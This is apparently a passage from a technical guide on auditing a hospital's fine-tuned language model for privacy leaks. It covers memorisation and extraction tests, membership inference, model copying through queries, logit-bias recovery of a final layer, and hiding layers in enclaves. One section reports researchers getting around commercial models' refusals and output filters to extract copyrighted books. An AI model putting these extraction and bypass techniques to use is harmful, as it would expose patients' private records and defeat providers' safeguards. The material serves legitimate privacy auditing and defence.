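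Real attackers rarely know this much, and Wen and colleagues left the attack out of their benchmark because its setting differs so much from the usual ones. The attack is still useful as a worst case, because an attacker can always ignore information. If nobody could recover a record while knowing all the others, nobody could recover it while knowing less. Differential privacy makes the same assumption, since its limit on the effect of one record has to hold even for an observer who knows the rest. The attack therefore directly tests a supplier's claim of differential privacy.

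The hospital's auditor can play this part because the hospital has all the letters. The natural targets are the letters that ranked highest in the membership tests. Recovering a letter this way doesn't show that the company could do the same. If the auditor fails, a better method might still work, and only a mathematical guarantee can rule that out.

### Getting a generative model to repeat its training text

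Language models continue text, so an attacker can supply the start of a training record and see whether the model writes the rest. The standard test takes 100 tokens of training text, prompts the model with the first 50, and counts a success if it produces the other 50 exactly. The probability of that is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

p(y | prompt) = p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × p(y₅₀ | prompt, y₁ … y₄₉)

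If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, it will produce a 50-token passage about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. At 0.9, it will produce the passage about once in 200 attempts, and at 0.99, in about 60% of attempts. A few more passes over the training data can therefore turn a passage that nobody could extract into one that the model often produces.

Nicholas Carlini and others extracted memorised text, including personal identifiers, from GPT-2 in 2021, and training photographs from image generators in 2023. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) collects estimates from this period that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences.

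Text that is repeated in the training data is more likely to be recovered, and a hospital's letters may repeat a lot, for instance when a doctor pastes the same medical history into the letter for each of a patient's ten admissions. Larger models also leak more, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found across Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The paper also found that checking only for exact copies misses leaks. For one passage, the probability of an exact copy was zero, but the probability of a copy within five token edits was 0.863. A letter with one comma out of place exposes the patient just as much, so the auditor should count near copies too.

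Fine-tuning can make a small dataset very easy to extract. SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs* fine-tuned Llama-7B, now an old model, on 1,000 samples of general text. The first 50 tokens of a sample were enough to recover the next 50 exactly for about a seventh of the samples after two passes over the data, half after three, and nine-tenths after four.

Very short prompts also worked. After two training passes, nearly 30% of samples had more than a one in ten chance of yielding their next 25 tokens from a two-token prompt. SAFR AI compares this to a hospital whose records each begin with the patient's name, though the experiment didn't use patient records. The hospital's dataset is 20 times larger than the experiment's, so these rates may not carry over. Its auditor should still run the extraction test after every pass, not only at the end.

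### Whole books, and safeguards that hide memorisation

Recent work has recovered far longer texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) covers 200 books and 14 models whose weights are public. Memorisation varied widely from book to book, but the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 appeared to have memorised most of several books and all of some.

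Commercial models have safeguards against this, such as training to refuse and filters on the output. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to get round them, using only the ordinary interface. These were their best results for the first Harry Potter book, counting only long near-verbatim stretches:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to work around refusals? |
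|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% of a book or less. Famous books are also an extreme case because copies and quotations of them appear all over the web, whereas a discharge letter may appear only once in the training data.

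The more relevant finding for a hospital is that a model can refuse to repeat text its weights still hold. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three commercial models on an ordinary writing task. When given plot descriptions, the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Fine-tuning on out-of-copyright novels had much the same effect, while machine-written stories had little. This suggests that fine-tuning restored the models' ability to reproduce text memorised in the original training.

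The hospital's auditor should therefore test the model without its filters and refusal instructions, and again after any later fine-tuning, because a department that adapts the assistant to a harmless new task could make old letters recoverable again.

Ordinary use reveals less training data than a deliberate attack. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared attacks, which used prompts taken from training documents, with prompts made of ordinary sentences that don't occur in the training data. The longest stretch of training text in each output averaged 25 to 32 tokens under attack and 13 to 18 with ordinary sentences. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much as under attack, but most of it was duplicated licences, code and templates. The hospital's assistant would probably also produce letter templates, and someone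 would have to read the output to find any patient's details among them.

### Turning a membership test into a recovery

Many recovery methods leave the attacker with many candidate records and no originals to check them against. The attacker can sort the candidates with a membership test. In SAFR AI's experiments, the fine-tuned model generated 20 continuations for each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the lowest loss under that model relative to its loss under the model before fine-tuning.

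A membership classifier has to be trained for the comparison it will make. SAFR AI's classifiers had learned to separate training text from other real text, and on models without fine-tuning they ranked the true continuation above 20 generated ones only about 20% of the time. After the researchers retrained them to separate training text from generated text, this rose to about 90%.

An attacker who could list every possible record could skip the generating step and run the membership test on each one. Wen and colleagues consider this impractical for images because there are too many combinations of pixels and no test is accurate enough. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, worked out a level of accuracy that would be enough.

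In their setting, the attacker designs the data distribution and draws a list of N candidate records from it. The training set consists of n random picks from that list. The attacker then receives the trained model and runs a membership test on every candidate. Let δ be a small probability of failure, and suppose that:

- the list has N = n²/δ candidates;
- the test flags, on average, at least a share q of the training records, where q is much larger than δ;
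- its false positive rate is at most about δ²/n².

Then, with probability roughly 1 − δ, every record the test flags is a training record, and on average it flags about q × n of them. The expected number of false alarms is at most N × δ²/n² = δ, so there are probably none. The list is also long enough that the training set rarely includes the same candidate twice, so each flagged record is a separate recovery. The result holds for any training method and any membership test that meets the conditions.

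Ignoring constant factors, the hospital's 20,000 letters and δ = 0.01 would give a list of 40 billion candidates, and the test would have to wrongly flag at most one non-member in four trillion. A test with the usual false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 40 million candidates on that list, so the theorem doesn't make it possible to recover unknown letters with today's membership tests.

An attacker gets fewer false alarms when the list of candidates is short. Suppose the attacker knows the wording of a patient's letter except for the diagnosis, and there are 300 plausible diagnoses. A false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 0.3 false alarms on average, so a single flag would probably reveal the diagnosis. However, the wrong versions share nearly all their text with the real letter, so the test may flag them much more often than unrelated letters. The auditor should measure the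 false positive rate on such variants, then multiply it by the number of versions an attacker would have to try. If this expected number of false alarms is well below one and the test usually flags the true version, an attacker can use the test to recover the diagnosis, even if no prompt makes the model output the letter.

Levi and Dagan also prove a broader result for problems with a convex loss, which has no false low points where training can get stuck. For any training method that is accurate on every data distribution, there is some distribution on which an attacker can recover a constant fraction of the training records without trying every possible record. This worst case is far from the hospital's situation because the attacker chooses the distribution to suit the training method, and the number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as the eighth power of the number of records.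 For 20,000 letters, that eighth power is about 10³⁴.

### What an attacker could have guessed without the model

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a recovery test can easily mislead if the tester tries it only on training text. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence and treats success as a sign of memorisation. The researchers used it to get Llama 2 13B to produce a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

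They address this by running the same test on comparable text that the model has never seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training set and 5,000 newer ones. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recoveries could be guesses. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so longer matches are less common but stronger evidence of recovery.

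The same comparison can be made precise for a single letter. The auditor scores the letter, for example by the probability that the model gives to its second half, and scores N letters from held-out patients in the same way. Then

p = (1 + number of held-out letters that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If one of 2,000 held-out letters matches or beats the letter being tested, p is 2/2,001, or about 0.1%. If the model had memorised nothing, about one letter in 1,000 would have a p-value this low by chance, so an auditor testing 20,000 letters should expect about 20. Cooper and colleagues had to use later articles for comparison, so their two sets of articles also differed in date. The hospital can avoid this problem by reusing the patients it randomly held out for its membership tests.

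A reference model fine-tuned on the other letters, but not on this patient's, provides a baseline for judging recovered text. It has learned the hospital's template and its doctors' habits. If it produces the same text from the same prompt, an attacker could have obtained that text without this patient's letter. The public starting model needs no fine-tuning, but it is a weaker baseline because it was not trained on the template.

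The auditor should also score private details separately from the surrounding prose. If 60% of a ward's patients have high blood pressure, an attack that gets this diagnosis right for 62% of them has revealed very little. Overall coverage can also mislead. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues counted every match of five words or more. When they tested authors outside the fine-tuning data, runs of five to nine words made up 76.6% of the text they counted as recovered, and runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6%. They estimated from controls that chance matches were well below their totals, but a reader still needs the breakdown by length to judge how much continuous text the model reproduced.

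Memorised text may also be impractical to extract. If the model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, an attacker needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a newer book by the same author as the comparison. But with up to 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book exactly, or 18.7% allowing small changes. They found practically no memorisation of another book in the training data, *Killer Instinct*.

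The audit report should give both the share of letters memorised and the share that an attacker could extract within a stated number of queries. A limit on queries protects the extractable letters better than the memorised ones, because an attacker who can read the model's token probabilities can score a guessed letter without the model generating it. Both figures are minimums, since a different prompt may bring out a letter that the auditor's prompts did not.

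## Copying a model through its answers, and what the copy reveals

In the tests described so far, the tester queries the hospital's model, so the hospital can count the queries and cut them off. An attacker can avoid this by collecting enough answers to build a copy, then testing the copy in private for as long as they like. The risk to patients depends on how much of what the original memorised ends up in the copy.

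### What counts as a copy

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish attackers by their goals. A thief who wants to save the cost of training needs accuracy, meaning a copy that performs the task well. Other attackers need fidelity, meaning a copy that gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. If a hospital's classifier wrongly labels a type of harmless mole as malignant, a faithful copy would make the same mistake, while an accurate one would label the mole harmless. Fidelity matters more for privacy because membership tests rely on how the original responds to each record.

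The most ambitious attackers want the weights themselves. They can't recover them exactly from answers alone, because different weights can produce the same answers. For example, doubling all the weights into one neuron (one of the sums that a layer computes) and halving the weights out of it often leaves every answer unchanged, and so does reordering the neurons. Attackers can realistically aim for a set of weights that computes the same function as the original.

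High agreement between a copy and the original doesn't prove that an attacker has recovered the original's weights. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) rebuilt two small networks, with some inside access to the originals, and matched at least 98.9% of the originals' labels on new inputs. They warn that this doesn't identify the weights, since very different networks can give the same labels.

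Some networks are practically impossible to copy perfectly. Jagielski and colleagues describe a network of 30 neurons that outputs zero for all but a tiny fraction of possible images. Finding that fraction could take about 256¹⁰ queries, or roughly 10²⁴. But they designed that network to be hard to copy, so it is weak evidence about networks trained on ordinary data.

### Training a copy on the answers

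The simplest way to copy a model requires no knowledge of its weights. The attacker collects suitable inputs, records the model's answer to each one, and trains a new network to give the same answers. Developers use the same procedure, called distillation, to compress their own models.

Probabilities are more useful to the attacker than bare labels. Biswas and colleagues point out that a label chosen from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits of information, which is about 3.3 bits for ten classes. The probabilities also show how close each of the other classes came to being chosen.

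Jagielski and colleagues used this method on a classifier trained on a billion Instagram images, with 1.3 million public images as queries. The correct class was among their copy's top five predictions 94.3% of the time. The same network trained on the public images' own labels reached 93.7%, so an attacker who already had good labelled data gained little by copying the model.

Copying a model helps an attacker more when labels are scarce. On CIFAR-10, an attacker used 250 queries to make a copy with 88.0% accuracy, compared with 95.75% for the original. However, that attacker already had all of the original's training images and lacked only the labels, which in a hospital's case would mean already having the records.

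This method also has trouble reaching very high fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing classifier from the same random starting weights as the original, with the images in the same order. The copies agreed with the original on only 93.7% of test images, because small differences in how the hardware did the calculations changed some answers. On random noise, agreement fell to 65.7%.

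The copies matched the original most easily on typical images, so a copy may be least reliable on unusual patient records. This is somewhat reassuring, because membership tests are most likely to expose patients with such records.

### Solving for the weights where a network bends

A second method calculates the weights directly. It works on networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. As an input moves along a straight line, the output of such a network changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, which bends the graph of the output.

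Suppose that one neuron contributes this to the output:

5 × ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1)

When the neuron switches on, the slope of the output changes by 10 in the x₁ direction and −15 in the x₂ direction. The attacker doesn't know the factor of 5, but can tell from these two changes that the neuron's weights are in the ratio 2 to −3. The position of the bend then gives the constant term on the same scale.

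For a network with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output), the attack of Jagielski and colleagues has four steps.

1. Query the network along a line of inputs and locate the bends.
2. At each bend, measure the change of slope in every input direction, which gives one neuron's weights up to scale and sign.
3. Find the sign with further queries. The slope changes by the same amount whether a neuron switches on or its mirror image switches off, so the bend alone can't settle it.
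4. Solve for the last layer with ordinary linear equations, since the attacker now knows what goes into it.

One attack copied classifiers of handwritten digits. Copies of networks with up to 50,000 weights agreed with the originals on all 10,000 test images. Copies of networks with 100,000 weights, which took about 1.2 million queries, disagreed on two images. The attack needed the network's raw scores at 64-bit precision.

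Deeper networks are harder to copy because the attacker can't easily tell which layer a bend comes from, and small errors in one layer distort the calculation for the next. Cryptographers have worked on this since 2020, treating the weights like a secret key. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) credits earlier researchers with extracting a network of 1.2 million weights. But *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that one necessary step, finding each neuron's weights up to sign and scale, had previously worked only on networks of three layers or fewer.

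An attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes, but can trace the boundary where the label changes, which also bends where a neuron switches. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, used this method to recover trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Their copies agreed with the originals on at least 98.4% of random inputs.

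Copying each four-layer network took about 5 billion queries, and each six-layer network about 106 billion, although the networks had only about 14,000 weights each. Depth is part of the reason so many queries were needed. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that some neurons almost never switch off, and that finding inputs that switch them off gets exponentially harder in deeper networks. For some networks, the paper gets around this by working out the missing weights from later layers. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), nobody had yet extracted a common type of image network that uses max-pooling from its labels alone.

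A user of the hospital's assistant couldn't use these attacks. They require changing the input by tiny amounts, but a language model takes in whole tokens. The model also has billions of weights and contains parts other than ReLU layers. The closest result so far is in *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026), which describes recovering one complete block of the kind that language models use. That attacker could query the block separately, whereas a user of the assistant sees only the combined effect of all 32 blocks.

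### Reading a language model's final layer from its scores

The last layer of a language model is much easier to recover. It multiplies the activation for the current position by a table of weights, W, to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model then turns these scores into probabilities. The length of the activation, called the hidden width, is much smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Llama 7B, for example, has a hidden width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

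Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, made use of this mismatch. Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of 2. Its activation is (g₁, g₂), and its final layer computes these four scores:

(g₁, g₂, g₁ + g₂, 2g₁ − g₂)

An attacker sends three prompts and sees only the scores:

| Prompt | Activation (hidden from the attacker) | Scores |
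|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |

The scores for C are the scores for B minus the scores for A. The scores for any further prompt will also be some combination of the scores for A and B. Four scores could vary in four independent ways, but these vary in only two, so the attacker learns that the hidden width is 2.

The general argument is short. Put the scores from n prompts side by side in a matrix Q, and the hidden activations in a matrix H. Then

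Q = W · H

W has h columns, where h is the hidden width. Every column of Q is a combination of those columns, so Q can have at most h independent columns. To estimate h, the attacker sends more than h prompts and counts the independent columns of Q. Rounding makes the count slightly inexact, but on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

The same scores also reveal W, up to an unknown change of coordinates. In the example, the attacker can use the scores for A and B as the two columns of a substitute for W. If the activations are changed to match, this substitute gives exactly the same scores as W.

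Commercial services didn't show all the scores, but many let users add a bias to chosen tokens and see the log-probabilities of the top five. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside a reference token. They subtracted the reference token's log-probability and the known bias from each token's log-probability to get its original score relative to the reference. They repeated this across the vocabulary to recover the remaining scores.

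With OpenAI's permission, they tested five of its models that were available in January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that every width they found was correct:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
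| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. In a model the size of Llama 7B, the final layer holds about 131 million weights, or roughly 2% of the total.

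The hospital keeps this layer on its own machines to hide it from the company, but a user could still recover it if the interface offers the same two options. The user could then compare the recovered layer with the public starting weights to check whether fine-tuning had changed it.

### From the copy to the records

A copy can acquire the original model's abilities without containing any of its training records. If a rival fed invented notes to the hospital's assistant and trained a new model on the resulting drafts, the new model could learn to write good discharge letters without being trained on a real one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying the abilities of American models through "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

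Records are exposed when the model's answers contain traces of them. If the assistant put a real patient's details into a draft, those details would enter the rival's training data. A faithful copy of a classifier may also reproduce the differences in confidence that membership tests rely on. In either case, the copy contains nothing about the records beyond what was in the answers and what the attacker already knew, but the attacker can test it in private as many times as they like.

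Xiao, Ye and colleagues showed in *MExMI* (2022) that a better copy of a model can improve membership inference, which can in turn improve the copy. Their attacker starts with a pool of unlabelled images and runs a membership test on the copy after each round of queries. The attacker then chooses further queries from the images that look like training data and gives those images more weight when training the copy.

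With 16,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, this raised the copy's agreement with the original model from 82.9% to 94.1%. Up to 84.1% of the images that the attack flagged as members were in the training data. An earlier membership attack with unlimited queries to the original model reached 75.3%.

But the pool contained all 50,000 of the original model's training images, mixed with 100,000 others. When Xiao and colleagues removed the training images, agreement rose only from 76.3% to 79.1%. Most of the benefit therefore goes to attackers who already hold many of the real records and want to know which ones the model trained on. A stranger wouldn't have those records, but an insurer with its own files on a hospital's patients might.

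*LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) copies a model using only its predicted labels, without probabilities. The attacker starts with records similar to those in the training set, about a tenth as many. The attacker alters these at random, gets the original model's labels for the altered records on which the current copy is least confident, and retrains the copy with those labels. Once the copy is good enough, the attacker runs a label-only membership test on it.

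By their count, an earlier label-only test needed about 10,000 queries for each record. A million queries would therefore cover only 100 records, whereas a copy built with the same million can test any number. They tried this on location check-ins, shopping records and Texas hospital discharge records:

| Dataset | Queries | Agreement with the original | Membership AUROC on the copy | Membership AUROC on the original |
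|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1,000 | 47.4% | 0.590 | 0.892 |
| Location | 10,000 | 76.9% | 0.836 | 0.892 |
| Location | 100,000 | 91.3% | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Purchase | 10,000 | 59.2% | 0.566 | 0.873 |
| Purchase | 100,000 | 72.7% | 0.715 | 0.873 |
| Purchase | 1,000,000 | 96.2% | 0.865 | 0.873 |
| Texas hospital | 10,000 | 54.8% | 0.521 | 0.842 |
| Texas hospital | 100,000 | 78.0% | 0.716 | 0.842 |
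| Texas hospital | 1,000,000 | 88.6% | 0.811 | 0.842 |

With enough queries, the copies leaked membership almost as badly as the originals. But the researchers had deliberately overfitted the originals, which were almost perfect on their training records and only 51% to 65% accurate on new ones. Even a crude test works against such models: flag every correctly labelled record as a member. On an equal mix of members and non-members from the Texas data, this test would be right about 74% of the time with one query per record, compared with 76.6% for the attack through the best Texas copy.

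The gap was much wider on the shopping data, at 85.0% to about 67%, so the copy helped there. On the Texas data, the copy also did worse than the original at low false positive rates.

### Why leaky models can be harder to steal

In *ML-DOCTOR*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2022) found what looks like the opposite pattern. They trained 20 image classifiers, using five network designs on each of four datasets, and attacked all of them. Models more vulnerable to membership inference tended to be less vulnerable to stealing, with a correlation of −0.821 between the success of the two attacks.

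Overfitting makes a model's training records easier to detect, but it also makes the model's answers depend heavily on the particular records it memorised, so a thief without those records has trouble reproducing the answers. On a simple dataset of clothing images, where the original was 91% accurate on new images, a copy agreed with it 92.7% of the time. On a harder dataset, where the original was only 52% accurate on new images, agreement was 52.4%.

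The twenty models are weaker evidence than twenty independent cases would be, because they were trained on only four datasets, which differ in more than overfitting. But Liu and colleagues also tracked models on two of the datasets during training. Between 10 and 100 passes over the data, membership inference became more effective and stealing became less effective, which supports their explanation.

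The correlation is compatible with *MExMI* and *LoMime* because it compares different models, while they show what a determined attacker can do to one model. An overfitted model takes more queries to copy, but the originals in *LoMime* were badly overfitted and a million queries were enough to copy them. A model that hardly overfits is easier to copy, but the copy should reveal less about who was in the training data. A hospital therefore gains nothing by letting its model overfit in order to hinder copying.

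The membership results here all come from classifiers, most of them small, not from language models fine-tuned on letters. The hospital's auditor should test the original model first, because that shows what leakage a copy could inherit. If the original leaks, the auditor can build a copy using a fixed number of queries and run the same membership test on it to see how much of the leaked information an outsider could get that way.

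### What private end layers change

Keeping the first and last layers private doesn't stop an ordinary user from copying the model. The answers come from the whole network, so a copy trained on them imitates all of it, and the person making the copy doesn't need to know which layers are private.

The company is in a stronger position if it also has a user account, because it can then collect matching inputs and outputs for each private end separately. When it types its own prompt, it knows the words that went into the head and receives the activations that came out. It also knows what it sent back to the tail and can read the resulting answer. It can use these pairs to train a copy of each end, starting from the public weights.

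If the hospital kept only the final layer private and the interface showed that layer's scores, the company could solve for the layer with linear equations instead of training a copy. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers did something very similar in 2021, recovering a private final layer on top of a public model. The hospital's tail also includes blocks 31 and 32, so the company can't solve for it this way, but it can still train a copy. The hospital should therefore treat any account open to the company's staff as part of what the company can see.

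The split also exposes the company, because the hospital can send any activations to the body and read its full output. This gives the hospital more direct access to the body than any user has.

### Limits on queries and outputs

How well a query limit works depends on the attack. A limit of 10,000 queries would have kept the *LoMime* copies close to random guessing on the shopping and hospital data, but not on the location data, where AUROC had already reached 0.836. Recovering weights from labels takes billions of queries, so almost any limit would stop it.

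Attackers can get round a daily query limit by opening more accounts. At 200 queries a day per account, a million queries would take almost 14 years with one account but 50 days with 100. A hospital that gives accounts only to named staff can prevent this far more easily than a public service can.

Rounding or hiding the scores strongly protects against attacks that solve for weights, since those attacks depend on tiny differences between outputs. Jagielski and colleagues say that altering the probabilities, removing some of them or returning only the label would each defeat their method. These measures give only weak protection against attackers who train a copy on the answers. In Jagielski and colleagues' Instagram experiment, showing only the top five probabilities lowered the copy's accuracy from 94.3% to 94.2%. In *MExMI*, showing only the top score lowered the copy's agreement with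 the original model from 94.1% to 91.0%.

Protecting a language model's final layer depends mostly on what the interface offers. Hiding the log-probabilities isn't enough, because Carlini and colleagues could also find the scores by adjusting the biases until a different token ranked first. That took 3.7 queries per score at best, compared with a quarter of a query when they could see the top five log-probabilities. Removing the bias option, or replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, would block the attack, and a tool for drafting discharge letters has little need for either.

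Detection has the weakest support. Some systems look for unusual patterns of queries, but Jagielski and colleagues point out that an attacker can bypass them by training on ordinary inputs chosen in advance. Carlini and colleagues also say that attackers can often defeat such systems. Neither group tested detection. It might still catch the attacks that solve for the model's weights, because their inputs look nothing like clinical notes.

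Training with differential privacy doesn't prevent copying, but it can reduce what a copy reveals. Liu and colleagues found it effective in general against membership inference but not against copying. When Oksuz and colleagues used a weak setting on the location data (ε = 20, where smaller values mean stronger protection), the AUROC for membership inference on the copy fell from 0.896 to 0.735, while the original's accuracy on new records fell by less than one percentage point.

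## Hiding some layers of a finished model

The company in the hospital example holds 28 fine-tuned blocks when training ends, so it starts with most of the model's weights, whereas someone who copies a model through its answers starts with none. Anyone who buys or steals those blocks is in the same position as the company. How much they can learn about the letters depends on what the blocks retained and how well they can replace the missing head and tail.

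Most of the evidence comes from research on phones. A developer who puts a model on a customer's phone can run some layers in an enclave, a protected area of the processor that the rest of the phone, including its operating system, can't read. Enclaves are slow and have little memory, so developers want to hide as few layers as possible. The enclave corresponds to the hospital's own machines, and the rest of the phone corresponds to the company's. However, a phone's owner can always query the complete model, while the company needs a user account to do so.

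### Which layers retain the most

Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Characterizing and Limiting Information Exposure in DNN Layers*, scored each layer of a small image classifier separately. They trained the classifier on half of a dataset, then took one layer at a time, froze the others and trained that layer further in two ways. Training on the same half alone encourages the layer to memorise it, while training on both halves discourages this. Each time they measured the gap ε, which is the average loss on the other half minus the average loss on the original half. The layer's exposure score is

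R = (ε_one half − ε_both halves) / ε_one half

If the gap is 1.00 after further training on one half and 0.37 after training on both, the score is 0.63.

The first layer had the lowest score on all three datasets. Scores rose through the network and peaked at the last convolutional layer, just before the output layer. The peak was 0.63 on two datasets and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Mo and colleagues suggest that early layers learn generic features such as colours and corners, which they would learn from any set of photographs, while late layers learn details that can identify a particular image.

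The score measures how easily a layer memorises data when someone trains it further on its own. Researchers would still have to run an attack to find out what can be read from that layer after ordinary training.

### Hiding only the last layer

The following year, the same group ran a membership test in *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020), with the last layers of image classifiers hidden in the kind of secure enclave found in phones. Their attacker feeds a record into the network and collects everything visible: each layer's activation, the final output, the loss, and the gradients of the loss for each layer's weights. Small networks condense each of these, and a classifier combines the results to predict whether the record was in the training set. To train that classifier on CIFAR-100, the attacker used 25,000 of the model's 50,000 training images, so the test assumes an attacker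 who already knows half of the training set.

When the attacker could see every layer of an AlexNet (an older image network), 84.7% of the images flagged as training data had been used in training. Hiding only the last layer reduced this precision to 51.1%, about the same as guessing, and added around 3% to the computing time. Hiding the first layers instead made no significant difference.

The likely reason is that the attacker needs the last layer to compute the loss. Without it, they can't get the model's output, the loss, or the gradients for the visible layers, since backpropagation starts from the loss, so they have only the activations. This explanation fits the results better than the idea that the last layer holds most of the memorised detail, because the 2019 scores peaked one layer earlier, in a layer that this arrangement leaves exposed. Precision was also close to 50% when the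 attacker watched the phone fine-tune the model and so saw gradients arriving from the enclave.

A precision of 50% means that this attack failed, but the models were still leaking. The AlexNet was right on 97.0% of its training images and 43.9% of new ones. The crude label-only test, which flags every correctly classified image, does better on these models than the elaborate one did:

| Model trained on CIFAR-100 | Precision with all layers visible | Precision with last layer hidden | Precision of flagging every correct answer |
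|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 84.7% | 51.1% | 69% |
| VGG-7 | 71.5% | 50.5% | 57% |
| ResNet-110 | 88.3% | 50.6% | 58% |

The last column follows from the accuracies that Mo and colleagues report, for an equal mix of members and non-members.

Later work on other networks also found that the last layers matter most for membership inference. In *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024) tested attackers who can see only some layers, as happens naturally in split learning. Membership inference depended more on access to the later layers, while model inversion relied heavily on the first ones. In one case, encrypting a single layer reduced membership leakage by a factor of 17.8. They deliberately trained on small datasets to make their models leak. In their setting, an attacker who can't see the last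 layer can't compute the loss, but an attacker who builds a replacement for that layer can.

### An attacker who fills in the missing layers

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-step attack in which the attacker has a public pre-trained model of the same design as the private one.

1. Copy the exposed weights into the public model, which supplies the layers that the enclave hides.
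2. Query the complete private model with a small set of inputs, fewer than 1% of the number of training records, and train the patched model to give the same labels.
3. Run a membership test on the patched model, whose confidence scores the attacker can now read.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to one example of each of five kinds of partial hiding, using three network designs and four image datasets. The table gives the membership test's average accuracy over the twelve combinations of design and dataset, where guessing scores 50%. It also gives the average share of the model's computation that had to run in the enclave before the attacker did no better than against a completely hidden model.

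| What the enclave hides | Membership accuracy | Share to hide for full protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | – |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 64% | 17% |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 67% | 68% |
| The 1% of weights with the largest values (Magnitude) | 62% | 56% |
| A random 20% of layers, with the rest rescaled (SOTER) | 58% | 42% |
| Non-linear layers, with the rest disguised (ShadowNet) | 70% | not applicable |
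| The whole model | 50% | 100% |

The averages don't show that hiding layers sometimes failed completely. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, hiding the last layer lowered the attacker's accuracy only from 82.75% to 81.10%. On average, ShadowNet did no better than hiding nothing, because the attacker could recover 95% of its disguised weights by comparing them with the public ones.

The patched models also worked well as copies. With the last layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 hidden, the attacker's copy was 87.6% accurate, compared with 19.9% when the whole model was hidden and 95.9% when none of it was.

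These figures aren't directly comparable with the DarkneTZ ones, because the attackers differed and the two sets of experiments share only one case, an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100. But the newer attack removes the obstacle that stopped the older one. A substitute last layer gives the attacker an approximate output and loss, and the exposed layers in front of it still carry the effects of private training.

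The right-hand column offers some support for keeping several late layers private. Hiding enough of them stopped this membership test, and required hiding far less computation than hiding early layers did. However, the share of computation that had to be hidden ranged from 3% to 24%, and Zhang and colleagues found no way to predict it without testing each model on each dataset. The hospital's two tail blocks are about 6% of its model's blocks, which is within that range, but the range comes from image classifiers and isn't a reliable guide to language models. Preventing copying required hiding late layers that made up 82% of the computation on average.

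The 50% for a completely hidden model isn't guaranteed either. It applies to an attacker who makes few queries and works through a copy of the model. The crude label test would still work on an overfitted model, and Zhang and colleagues state that they don't try to stop leaks through the labels themselves.

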